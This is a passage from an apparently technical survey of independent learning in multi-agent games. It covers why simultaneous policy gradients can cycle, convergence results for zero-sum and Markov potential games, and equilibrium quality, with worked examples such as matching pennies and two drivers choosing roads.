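This makes exploration decisive, and critics have therefore questioned the settings of the original experiment. According to the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learners that explore enough. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and that the simulations commit all competitors to the same algorithm from the same moment. According to the review, there is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set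 prices at all. The high prices in the simulations are well established, but these objections weaken the case for expecting them from real sellers.

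## Why simultaneous policy gradients can circle an equilibrium

A Q-learner can change its whole policy when one estimate overtakes another, whereas an agent that follows a policy gradient changes its action probabilities gradually. Suppose each agent $i$ has policy parameters $\theta_i$ and keeps updating them by

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}V_i(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n),$$

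where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If all agents update at the same time, this is simultaneous gradient play.

With one agent, or with several that share a reward, gradient play is ordinary gradient ascent on a single function. If the gradients are exact and the steps small enough, every update increases that function, so the policies can never return to an earlier point. When the rewards differ, each agent ascends its own function, which changes as the other agents update their policies. No function then has to increase at every step, and the policies can cycle.

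### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The first agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the second agent gets the opposite. Let $x$ be the first agent's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let $y$ be the same for the second agent. The expected payoffs are $xy$ and $-xy$, and the only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where both agents toss fair coins. The gradients are $y$ and $-x$, so the updates are

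$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

because the cross terms $2\eta xy$ and $-2\eta xy$ cancel. At $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01, and the distance grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. The agents complete a lap around the equilibrium every 63 steps or so. If they start at $x=0.1$ and $y=0$, one of them is playing a single action all the time after about 470 steps.

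A smaller learning rate only slows the spiral. The factor $1+\eta^2$ is greater than 1 for every $\eta$, so the agents never get closer to the equilibrium than they were at the start, even if they shrink their steps over time.

### The rotating part of a game

The same calculation works near an equilibrium of other games. Put all the agents' parameters in one vector $z$, and let $v(z)$ contain each agent's gradient of its own payoff. The matrix of derivatives of $v$ is the game's Jacobian, $J$. If the gradients vanish at the equilibrium and the agents are a small displacement $d$ away from it, gradient play moves them in the direction $Jd$. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) splits this matrix into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

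$$J=S+A,\qquad S=\tfrac12(J+J^{\top}),\qquad A=\tfrac12(J-J^{\top}).$$

Since $d^{\top}Ad=0$ for every displacement $d$ from the equilibrium, the antisymmetric part $A$ always pushes the agents at a right angle to $d$. Only the symmetric part $S$ pushes them towards the equilibrium or away from it. When there is a single objective, $J$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric, so there is no rotation. In matching pennies $S$ is zero, so there is only rotation. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) defines potential games as those where $A$ is zero everywhere and Hamiltonian games as those where $S$ is zero everywhere.

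Most games have both parts. Suppose each agent in matching pennies also receives a small penalty for favouring one side, a simple form of regularisation, so that the payoffs are $xy-0.05x^2$ and $-xy-0.05y^2$. At $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the squared distance by $0.99^2+0.1^2=0.9901$, and the agents spiral inwards. At $\eta=0.3$, the factor is $0.97^2+0.3^2=1.0309$, and they spiral outwards again. When there is rotation, the learning rate must be small relative to the inward pull for the agents to converge.

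The split describes the matrix at one point and does not always extend to the whole game. According to *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024), not every game is the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game.

### Average and last iterates

The joint policy at the end of learning (the last iterate) can be very different from the average of all the policies along the way (the average iterate). After 400 steps of matching pennies from the same starting point, the agents show heads 29% and 20% of the time, and their possible gains from switching add up to 1.02. Over those steps, their policies average 51% and 49% heads, and the possible gains from switching away from these averages add up to only 0.03.

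The averages are good because $x$ changes by $\eta y$ at every step, so the sum of the $y$ values is the total change in $x$ divided by $\eta$. As long as both agents stay between −1 and 1, the average of $y$ over $T$ steps is at most $2/(\eta T)$ in size, and the same bound holds for the average of $x$.

In any two-player zero-sum matrix game, the summed exploitability of the average policies equals the two agents' total regret divided by the number of rounds. The average policies therefore converge to equilibrium if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for zero-sum polymatrix games, where each agent plays a matrix game against every neighbour on a network and uses one policy against all of them. But low regret does not guarantee that the last iterate converges. *Uncoupled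 and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) cites a proof that, when agents see only their own payoffs, the last iterate fails to converge for some algorithms with the best possible order of regret.

Averaging is also awkward when the policies are neural networks, because averaging the weights does not average the action probabilities. Even with a single weight $w$ and an action probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$, the weights 0 and 4 give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, while the average weight of 2 gives 0.88. An agent could store all its old networks and draw one at random for each episode, but this takes a lot of memory. It could also train another network to imitate the average, but this adds an approximation error.

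Cai and colleagues found a way to turn average iterates into last iterates. Each agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm internally and does the following in round $t$:

1. It gets a policy $x^t$ from the algorithm but does not play it.
2. It plays the average $\bar x^t$ of all the policies the algorithm has produced so far.
3. It observes $\bar u^t$, the expected payoff of each of its actions against what the others played.
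4. It computes $u^t=t\,\bar u^t-(u^1+\dots+u^{t-1})$ and passes this to the algorithm.

The last step recovers the payoffs the agent would have faced if the others had played their internal policies. In matching pennies, suppose the second agent's algorithm produces $y=0.4$ and then $y=-0.2$. The second agent plays 0.4 and then the average, 0.1. In round two, the first agent calculates $2\times0.1-0.4=-0.2$, which is the second agent's internal policy, though the first agent never observed it. The internal algorithms learn as if they were playing each other directly, while the agents play the averages of the policies these algorithms produce.

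The reduction needs payoffs that are linear in the agent's own policy and in the joint policy of the others. All two-player matrix games and polymatrix games qualify, but the average is guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium only if the game is zero-sum. For zero-sum games, Cai and colleagues obtain an exploitability of order $\log d/T$ after $T$ rounds with $d$ actions per agent. All agents must use the method and start together, because the formula assumes that the others are also playing running averages. The method does not help with neural networks, since each agent still has to average its own policies. Cai and colleagues leave Markov games to future work.

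If agents see only the payoff of the action they took, they must hold each averaged policy for a long block of rounds to estimate the payoffs of the other actions, and the rate falls to about $T^{-1/5}$. *The Harder Path*, by Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, proves that if agents learn without coordination under such feedback, no method can beat $T^{-1/4}$ for the last iterate, whereas the average iterate can achieve $T^{-1/2}$. It also gives two algorithms that reach the $T^{-1/4}$ limit. The intuition is that in some games, an agent near its equilibrium policy makes all of its opponent's actions almost equally good, so the opponent learns very slowly which action is better.

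### Linear-quadratic games

Averaging can also fail completely. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied games whose states and actions are vectors of real numbers. The state follows

$$z(t+1)=Az(t)+\sum_iB_iu_i(t),$$

and agent $i$ wants to minimise the sum over time of $z^{\top}Q_iz+u_i^{\top}R_iu_i$. Its policy is a matrix $K_i$ that sets the action $u_i=-K_iz$, and it follows the exact gradient of its cost. The matrices $Q_i$ and $R_i$ are positive definite, at least one agent can stabilise the system, and the random starting states cover every direction.

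In such games, policy gradients converge to the optimum when there is one agent. With two agents whose costs are exactly opposed, they converge to the equilibrium at least when they start near it. Mazumdar and colleagues also proved that, with any number of agents, all the agents' gradients are zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so the agents cannot get stuck anywhere else.

But gradient descent may move the agents away from an equilibrium. Suppose one agent chooses $x$ to minimize $\tfrac12x^2+2xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimize $\tfrac12y^2+2xy$. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where neither can lower its cost alone. At $x=0.1$ and $y=-0.1$, the gradients are −0.1 and 0.1, so gradient descent raises $x$ and lowers $y$, moving both further from the equilibrium. The agents return to it only if they start exactly on the line $x=y$. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that in a linear-quadratic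 game whose equilibrium is a saddle of this kind, agents starting at random nearby have zero probability of converging to it, however small their steps.

To find out how common this is, they generated games with two agents, a two-dimensional state and one-dimensional actions. They fixed the first agent's matrices and described the second agent's by three numbers:

$$B_2=\begin{pmatrix}b\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&q\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_2=r.$$

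For each setting, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium of each game and checked whether it was a saddle. The share of games with a saddle equilibrium ranged from 0% to about 25% across settings, and was highest at $b=0$, $q=0.01$ and $r\approx0.35$.

These shares depend on the chosen matrices, so they are not estimates of how often policy gradients fail in general. The results at $b=0$ are also hard to reconcile. Mazumdar and colleagues report that at least 5% of games were counterexamples at $b=0$ for every $q$ and $r$ they tried, but also that they found none for $b$ from −0.5 to 0.5 with $q=0.01$ and $r=0.1$. The existence of counterexamples does not depend on either figure.

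In two of the games, Mazumdar and colleagues started the agents within 0.25 of the equilibrium and used a step size of 0.05. The agents moved away from the equilibrium and settled into the same cycle from different starting points. Unlike in matching pennies, the average of their policies was not an equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues argue that sampled gradients and actor-critic methods have the same problem, because both follow the same dynamics with noise added.

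### One fast agent and one slow agent

Two-player zero-sum Markov games allow stronger guarantees, but averaging policies does not provide them. The argument for averaging in matrix games requires an agent's return to be linear in its policy. It does not apply to Markov games, because an agent that changes its policy in one state also changes how often it reaches other states.

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) solved this by giving the agents different learning rates. In the extreme case, the second agent always plays its best response, which in matching pennies is $y=-1$ when $x$ is positive and $y=1$ when $x$ is negative. The first agent moves towards $x=0$ by $\eta$ per step and then stays within $\eta$ of it, while the second agent keeps switching between $y=-1$ and $y=1$.

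In a Markov game the fast agent has to learn its response. Both agents see the state, their own actions and the rewards, and in each episode they do the following:

1. Each agent plays its current policy, mixed with a small share of uniformly random actions.
2. It estimates its gradient by multiplying the episode's total reward by the sum of $\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the steps.
3. The slow agent moves down its gradient with a learning rate of order $\varepsilon^{10.5}$, and the fast agent moves up its own with a rate of order $\varepsilon^6$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy.

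The fast agent stays close to a best response, so the slow agent is in effect improving its worst-case result. The proof also uses gradient dominance, which means that when the opponent's policy is fixed, a policy whose gradient is nearly zero is close to a best response.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and some minimum probability that the game ends at each step. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, the size of the game and a coefficient that measures how hard it is to reach the states that matter against a best-responding opponent. However, the learning rates are extremely small. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the fast agent's rate is $10^{-6}$, and the slow agent's is about 30,000 times smaller. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents of $\varepsilon$.

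The guarantee covers only the slow agent, and only on average over the run. A policy picked at random from that agent's history has an expected worst-case loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Getting a good policy for both agents takes a second run with the roles reversed. The agents must also agree beforehand on who will be slow, so they need some coordination even though they exchange no messages while learning.

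Sayin and Cetiner (2022), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, analysed a different method, which combines Q-learning with best responses to the opponent's past play. It converges if the discount factor is less than the product of the ratios between the agents' step sizes. When the discount factor is close to 1, the agents meet this condition only if they learn at nearly the same speed, which is the opposite of what the policy-gradient proof needs.

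Equal learning rates can also work for policy gradients if each agent corrects for the rotation. In the extragradient method, the agents take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and then use those gradients to update from the original point. In matching pennies, each update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$. At $\eta=0.1$, the distance falls to 61% of its original value in 100 steps, whereas plain gradient updates increase it to 164%.

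In experiments by Daskalakis and colleagues, the extragradient method also converged in small zero-sum Markov games, but they could not prove that it always does. Existing proofs relied on the Minty property, which requires that the agents' combined gradient step never points away from some fixed joint policy. Daskalakis and colleagues found a game with a single state and two actions per agent in which this fails. In *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) weakened the property enough to cover that game. They showed that, with exact gradients, a close relative of the extragradient method reaches an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations in zero-sum games where only one agent influences the transitions.

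### Learning from payoffs with equal roles

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, designed a method in which both agents follow the same rule and see only the states, their own actions and their own payoffs. Each agent keeps a policy $\pi_i$, a table $q_i$ and a value estimate $v_i$. In every step of an inner loop, it does the following:

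1. In every state, it moves its policy a small distance towards a smoothed best response, $\pi_i\leftarrow\pi_i+\beta\,(\sigma_\tau(q_i)-\pi_i)$, where $\sigma_\tau$ is Tan's exponential rule with temperature $\tau$.
2. It plays an action $a$ in the current state $s$ and observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It moves $q_i(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma v_i(s')$ with a step size $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$.

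After $K$ steps, the agent replaces $v_i(s)$ with the average of $q_i(s,a)$ under its current policy and starts the loop again. This is an approximate version of Shapley's value iteration. Each agent updates its $q_i$ table quickly and its policy slowly, so neither agent has to learn more slowly than the other. They still need the same $K$, since both must hold their $v_i$ fixed during the same steps.

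The proof assumes that at least one joint policy visits all states without falling into a periodic cycle. In their first version, Chen and colleagues put the number of samples at about $1/\varepsilon^2$, or about $1/\varepsilon$ for matrix games. These figures apply to the last iterate but leave out a bias from the smoothing, which can be as large as $2\tau\log A$ in a matrix game with $A$ actions per agent. To remove this bias, the agents must lower $\tau$, but Chen and colleagues note in the final version that the sample bound then grows exponentially in $1/\tau$. For two actions and $\tau=0.1$, their step-size condition for matrix games requires $\beta<10^{-28}\alpha$. The guarantee is therefore practical only for heavily smoothed policies.

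A 2024 sequel by the same group gives a polynomial rate of convergence to an actual Nash equilibrium. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, compares this rate with those of a 2021 method by Wei and colleagues, a 2023 method by the four researchers who later developed the averaging reduction, and a new algorithm. The bounds below are on exploitability after $t$ steps, where $\nu$ is any fixed positive number.

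| Method | Bound | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2021 | $t^{-1/8}$ | End of the run |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | $t^{-1/8}$, in expectation | End of the run |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | Every step |
| Zhang, 2026 | $t^{-1/4}$ | Every step |

The two methods with a rate of $t^{-1/8}$ need settings chosen for the length of the run, while the other two do not. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an exploitability of 0.1 takes about $10^8$ steps at $t^{-1/8}$ and $10^4$ at $t^{-1/4}$. Fiegel and colleagues proved a limit for matrix games that also applies here, so the exponent of 1/4 cannot be improved.

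Zhang's agents keep their learning targets from shifting too quickly by separating value estimation from target updates, which earlier methods combined. A fast average estimates each state's value from observed rewards and transitions. The target values change only after the agents have a new sample from every state, and then only by a small, capped amount. A penalty keeps every action's probability above zero, and the agents relax it more slowly when their value estimates lag behind.

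All four methods assume that play keeps returning to every state. Zhang's proof requires a finite bound on the expected time to get from any state to any other under every pair of policies, though the agents don't need to know the bound. This excludes any game where the agents can avoid some states, such as a maze with a corridor that neither has to enter.

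## Markov potential games, where independent gradients converge

Simultaneous policy gradients do not rotate in a Markov potential game, because one function captures every agent's incentives. This function, the potential $\Phi_s(\pi)$, depends on the joint policy and the starting state. Suppose agent $i$ alone changes its policy, which turns the joint policy $\pi$ into $\pi'$. Then

$$V_i^{\pi'}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi_s(\pi')-\Phi_s(\pi)$$

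in every state $s$, so the agent's own value and the potential change by the same amount. This must hold for every agent and every such change. Each agent's value is therefore the potential plus a term that its own policy cannot influence. Every common-payoff game qualifies, with the shared value as the potential, but so do some games in which the agents compete.

### Two drivers and two roads

Suppose two drivers each choose one of two roads. Driving alone costs a driver 1, and sharing a road costs each driver 2. To find the potential, go through the drivers on each road and count 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The potential is $1+2=3$ if they share a road and $1+1=2$ if they don't. If they share and one of them switches, its cost falls from 2 to 1 and the potential falls from 3 to 2. The total cost falls from 4 to 2, because the other driver benefits too, so the total cost is not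 a potential. (These drivers lower the potential because they want low costs. Agents that want high rewards raise it.)

The two outcomes with separate roads are equilibria, and there is a third in which each driver picks a road by tossing a fair coin. Either road then has an expected cost of 1.5 for each driver, so neither gains by switching. Both would be better off on separate roads, at a cost of 1 each.

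Gradient play almost always avoids this worse equilibrium. Let $x$ be the first driver's probability of taking the first road minus its probability of taking the second, and let $y$ be the same for the second driver. Each driver's expected cost is $1.5+0.5xy$, so the updates are

$$x'=x-0.5\,\eta y,\qquad y'=y-0.5\,\eta x.$$

Each step multiplies the difference $x-y$ by $1+0.5\eta$ and the sum $x+y$ by $1-0.5\eta$. If $\eta=0.1$ and the drivers start at $x=0.1$ and $y=0$, they are permanently on separate roads after 62 steps. From the same start in matching pennies, the policies would spiral outwards. The drivers reach the coin-toss equilibrium only if they begin with identical policies, and even then any noise in their gradients would separate them.

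*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that this pattern holds in general. When agents maximize rewards, strict equilibria, where any agent that changes its policy alone does worse, are local maxima of the potential. Equilibria where every agent randomizes over all its actions are saddle points.

### Which games qualify

A game can be a potential game in each state separately without being a Markov potential game. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with small examples. In one of them, agents A and B each pick 0 or 1, and the state changes if their picks differ. In the first state A receives 2 and B receives 0, whatever they pick, and in the second state the rewards are reversed. Each state on its own is a potential game, because the picks don't affect the rewards in that state.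 But the picks do affect the next state, so in the first state A gains by matching B's pick and B gains by differing, as in matching pennies. The paper proves that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies. This game has none, so it is not a Markov potential game.

A game can also fail the test when its agents want to coordinate. In another example, two agents with partly shared interests stay in a state only as long as both choose a particular action. Each agent's policy then affects how long both collect their different rewards, and no function exactly matches both agents' gains from changing policy. Some function still rises whenever an agent benefits from changing its policy, so this is an ordinal potential game. Policy gradients converge in such games if the function is differentiable, but the proof gives no convergence rate.

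Conversely, a game can be a Markov potential game even though it contains a zero-sum stage. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, two agents play a zero-sum game, and one step later each receives the other's payoff from it, scaled up to cancel the discount. Each agent's discounted total over the two steps is therefore zero. The rest of the game is a potential game, and the chance of returning to the zero-sum stage does not depend on the agents' actions. The example is somewhat artificial, since the agents' choices in the zero-sum stage make no difference in the long run.

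Leonardos and colleagues also give a simple sufficient condition: every stage is a potential game, and the agents' actions do not affect the transitions.

### Why independent gradients converge

Leonardos and colleagues analysed an algorithm whose parameters are the action probabilities. At every step, each agent moves its probabilities along the gradient of its own value, then replaces the result with the nearest valid probabilities. The proof that this leads to an equilibrium has three parts.

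The first concerns smoothness. An agent's value differs from the potential only by a term that its own policy does not affect, so the two have the same gradient with respect to that policy. The agents' separate updates therefore add up to one step of gradient ascent on $\Phi$. This gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between two joint policies, where

$$\beta=\frac{2n\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

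for $n$ agents with at most $A$ actions each.

Smoothness guarantees ascent. With a learning rate of $1/\beta$, every step satisfies

$$\Phi(\pi^{t+1})-\Phi(\pi^t)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\lVert\pi^{t+1}-\pi^t\rVert^2.$$

The small learning rate matters because the agents move at the same time. If two drivers on the same road both switched completely, they would share the other road and the potential would not improve. Since the potential is bounded, the agents must eventually take a very short step, which means that following the gradient would bring almost no improvement.

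The last part is gradient domination, which Daskalakis and colleagues also used for zero-sum games. An agent's value is not a concave function of its policy, so in principle its gradient could vanish at a poor policy. But in the agent's induced decision problem, the possible gain from a best response $\pi_i^*$ satisfies

$$V_i^{(\pi_i^*,\,\pi_{-i})}-V_i^{\pi}\ \le\ \frac{D}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\pi_i'}\,(\pi_i'-\pi_i)^{\top}\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i^{\pi}.$$

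The right-hand side is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts, multiplied by a constant. If it is small for every agent, the joint policy is close to an equilibrium. The inequality covers only changes by a single agent, so it does not rule out the drivers' coin-toss equilibrium, which they can improve on only by changing their policies together.

With exact gradients, the agents reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium within a number of steps proportional to $nA/\varepsilon^2$. This guarantees that at least one joint policy during the run is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, without identifying which one. If the agents estimate their gradients from sampled episodes and keep exploring, the bound grows to order $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 64, compared with 4 for exact gradients.

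Leonardos and colleagues tested the method on eight agents that choose among four places. Every agent prefers crowded places, and some places are better than others. If more than four agents gather in one place, all eight agents receive a large penalty at every step until they spread out with two in each place. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best places and to spread out after a penalty. The learning rate was $10^{-4}$, thousands of times larger than the proof allows. At $10^{-3}$, the agents no longer converged consistently.

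### What the mismatch constant hides

The constant $D$ in the inequality is the distribution mismatch coefficient. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$, and let $d^\pi_\mu(s)$ be the discounted share of time that the agents spend there under $\pi$. Then

$$D=\max_{\pi}\max_s\frac{d^\pi_\mu(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

If the agents are equally likely to start in any of the $S$ states, $D$ can be almost as large as $S$. If they never start in a state that some policy can reach, $D$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The exact-gradient bound contains the factor $D^2S$, and the sampled one contains $D^4S^2$. With 1,000 states and a uniform start, these factors can approach $10^9$ and $10^{18}$.

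The constant appears because an agent's gradient in a state is proportional to how often the agents visit it. An agent may behave badly in a rarely visited state and have almost no gradient there to correct it. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, removed the visiting frequency from the update. Each agent moves its probabilities in every state by

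$$\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\leftarrow\text{Proj}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)+\eta\,\bar Q_i(s,\cdot)\big),$$

where $\bar Q_i$ is its $Q$-value averaged over the others' actions and Proj again finds the nearest valid probabilities. Rarely visited states now change as fast as the rest.

The resulting bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ contains the fourth power of the smaller of $D$ and $S$ instead of a separate factor of $S$. It is better than the earlier bound when $D$ is small and worse when $D$ is close to $S$. A smaller learning rate makes the bound less dependent on mismatch but worsens the rate to $1/\varepsilon^4$. In common-payoff games, Ding and colleagues obtained both the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate and the milder dependence on mismatch. They also proved a bound of about $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples for games with infinitely many states, if $\bar Q_i$ is a linear function of known features.

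They also show that an optimistic gradient method with a slowly changing critic converges in both two-player zero-sum and two-player common-payoff games, so agents can use it without knowing which of the two they are playing. The average exploitability falls as $T^{-1/6}$ over $T$ steps, so reaching 0.1 takes about a million steps, ignoring constants.

### Natural policy gradient

Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. If each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter, the update becomes

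$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\leftarrow\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A_i(s,a)\big)}{Z_i(s)},$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage averaged over the others' actions and $Z_i(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The visiting frequency cancels here too.

*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the last iterate converges to an equilibrium if all agents use the same small, constant learning rate. It gives no convergence rate. Ding and colleagues note that the result is also restricted to isolated fixed points. This excludes, for example, games where an agent has two actions with identical effects, since the agent can mix them in any proportion.

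Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, obtained a rate of $1/\varepsilon$, the same order as for a single agent. For games without states, their bound on the average exploitability over $K$ steps, measured by the largest gain of any agent, is

$$\frac{2\phi_{\max}}{K}\Big(1+\frac{2\sqrt n}{c\,\delta}\Big),$$

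where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest value of the potential. The constant $c$ is the smallest probability that any agent gave its best actions during the run, and $\delta$ is the smallest margin between an agent's best and second-best actions. Both can be tiny. If two drivers start on the same road with probability 0.999, $c$ is at most 0.001. Near the coin-toss equilibrium, the two roads cost almost the same, so $\delta$ is close to zero. A penalty that keeps all probabilities away from zero removes $c$ from the bound, but the rate returns to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

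Learning from samples still takes more data than these rates suggest. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, extended gradient domination to agents whose goals are not sums of rewards, such as imitating an expert or exploring evenly. When these goals have a potential, their method needs about $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples from the agents' own play, or $1/\varepsilon^4$ with a simulator that can start anywhere. According to *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024), any method needs at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Nash coordinate ascent needs $1/\varepsilon^3$, but its agents have to coordinate because they take turns learning a best response.

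| Method | Exact gradients | Sampled play |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, Leonardos and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^6$ |
| Without visiting frequencies, Ding and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^5$ |
| Natural policy gradient, Sun and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon$, if $\delta$ stays above zero | no bound |
| General goals, Barakat and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^5$ |

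### Games that are almost potential games

Few realistic games are known to fit the definition exactly. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Markov α-Potential Games* that it is also hard to check whether a game fits, except in special cases such as identical rewards. They therefore define a Markov α-potential game, in which the change in $\Phi$ matches the deviating agent's gain to within $\alpha$, the smallest error that any suitable function can achieve. A joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ is an $\alpha$-equilibrium.

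Every finite Markov game is an α-potential game for some $\alpha$, so the label alone guarantees nothing. In matching pennies, for instance, $\alpha$ is 2, and no agent can ever gain more than 2 anyway. The framework is useful when $\alpha$ is small. Guo and colleagues derived bounds for two kinds of games:

- In Markov congestion games, agents share resources such as roads, and the transitions depend on how heavily the agents use each resource. The bound on $\alpha$ grows with the number of states and resources and shrinks as the number of agents increases.
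- In perturbed team games, each agent's reward differs slightly from a common one. The bound is proportional to the size of the differences.

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) bounds the Nash regret of agents that observe the state and only their own realised costs. Nash regret is the average over the run of the largest gain available to any agent. If agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the bound falls as $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. If they update after every step, without ever resetting the game, it falls as $T^{-2/15}$. Ignoring constants, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps in the first case and 30 million in the second. An earlier actor-critic method could also learn without resets in exact potential games, but its proof gave no rate.

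Etesami's bounds do not contain the mismatch coefficient, but they include errors that remain however long the agents train. These errors depend on $\alpha$, on bias in the agents' estimates and on how much a single agent's action can change the transitions. The error from a single agent's effect on the transitions is present even in an exact potential game, so the bounds are most informative when each agent has little influence on the state.

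### Agents that see only part of the state

All these results assume that every agent sees the full state. When agents have only partial observations, an agent's best policy may depend on everything it has seen and done. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, found a class of games in which a short memory is enough. In these games, each agent receives noisy observations of its own local state, which only its own actions affect. The agents influence one another only through their rewards, which must have a potential at every step.

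The key assumption is filter stability. If two observers start with different beliefs about the state and then see the same actions and observations, each step must shrink the difference between their beliefs by at least a fixed proportion. Old observations therefore matter less and less, and an agent can base its policy on a window of recent ones. Treating these windows as states gives an ordinary Markov game that is close to a potential game, and its approximate equilibria are also approximate equilibria of the original game. The agents can learn such an equilibrium without communicating, and the resources they need do not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

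There can still be many possible windows. If each step halves the difference in beliefs, five steps reduce it to about 3% of its original size. A window spanning those steps contains six observations and five actions, so with five possible observations and four possible actions, each agent has $5^6\times4^5$, or 16 million, possible windows. The assumption of separate local states also rules out robots that block one another's path, but it fits transmitters that share a radio channel, one of the two cases in which Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the method.

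### How good the equilibrium is

Gradient ascent on the potential can stop at a local maximum. In the climbing game, where the potential is the shared payoff, the equilibrium worth 7 is a local maximum, and agents that start near it never reach the one worth 11.

Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, gave the first bounds on this loss for Markov potential games. They define the price of anarchy of a joint policy as the agents' total value divided by the highest total that any joint policy achieves, so a higher number is better. Their bound requires the game to be smooth in a different sense from the smoothness of the potential. If $V^\pi$ is the agents' total value, there must be constants $\lambda$ and $\nu$ such that

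$$\sum_i V_i^{(\bar\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}\ \ge\ \lambda V^{\bar\pi}-\nu V^{\pi}$$

for all joint policies $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$. Let $\pi$ be an equilibrium and $\bar\pi$ the best joint policy. No agent gains by switching to its part of $\bar\pi$, so the left-hand side is at most $V^\pi$. Rearranging gives

$$V^\pi\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\nu}\,V^{\bar\pi}.$$

Suppose the two drivers receive a reward of 1 for driving alone and 0 for sharing. The best constants are then $\lambda=\nu=1/2$, which guarantee at least a third of the best total. The coin-toss equilibrium, the worst of the three, achieves half. The ratio also changes if a constant is added to every reward. Adding 1, for example, would raise the same equilibrium to three quarters of the best total.

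This bound applies to any equilibrium, however the agents reach it. Chen and colleagues also bounded the total value during learning, but only for a version of natural policy gradient in which every agent improves its policy against the others' current ones and only the agent with the largest gain keeps its change. The agents are not fully independent in this version because their gains must be compared. In experiments with two, three and five agents and exact gradients, ordinary natural policy gradient converged faster and achieved the highest ratios overall, although the bound on value during learning does not cover it.

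## What independent learners can compute in general-sum games

Most general-sum games are neither zero-sum nor potential games, so the guarantees described so far do not cover them. In these games, researchers usually aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. Agents in a matrix game reach a coarse correlated equilibrium without coordinating if each keeps its own regret low, but this is much harder in a Markov game.

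### No-regret learning in matrix games

Suppose the agents play a matrix game for $T$ rounds, with joint policy $\pi^t$ in round $t$. Agent $i$'s regret is the most it could have gained by playing one action throughout:

$$R_i=\max_{a'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a',\pi_{-i}^t)-u_i(\pi^t)\big].$$

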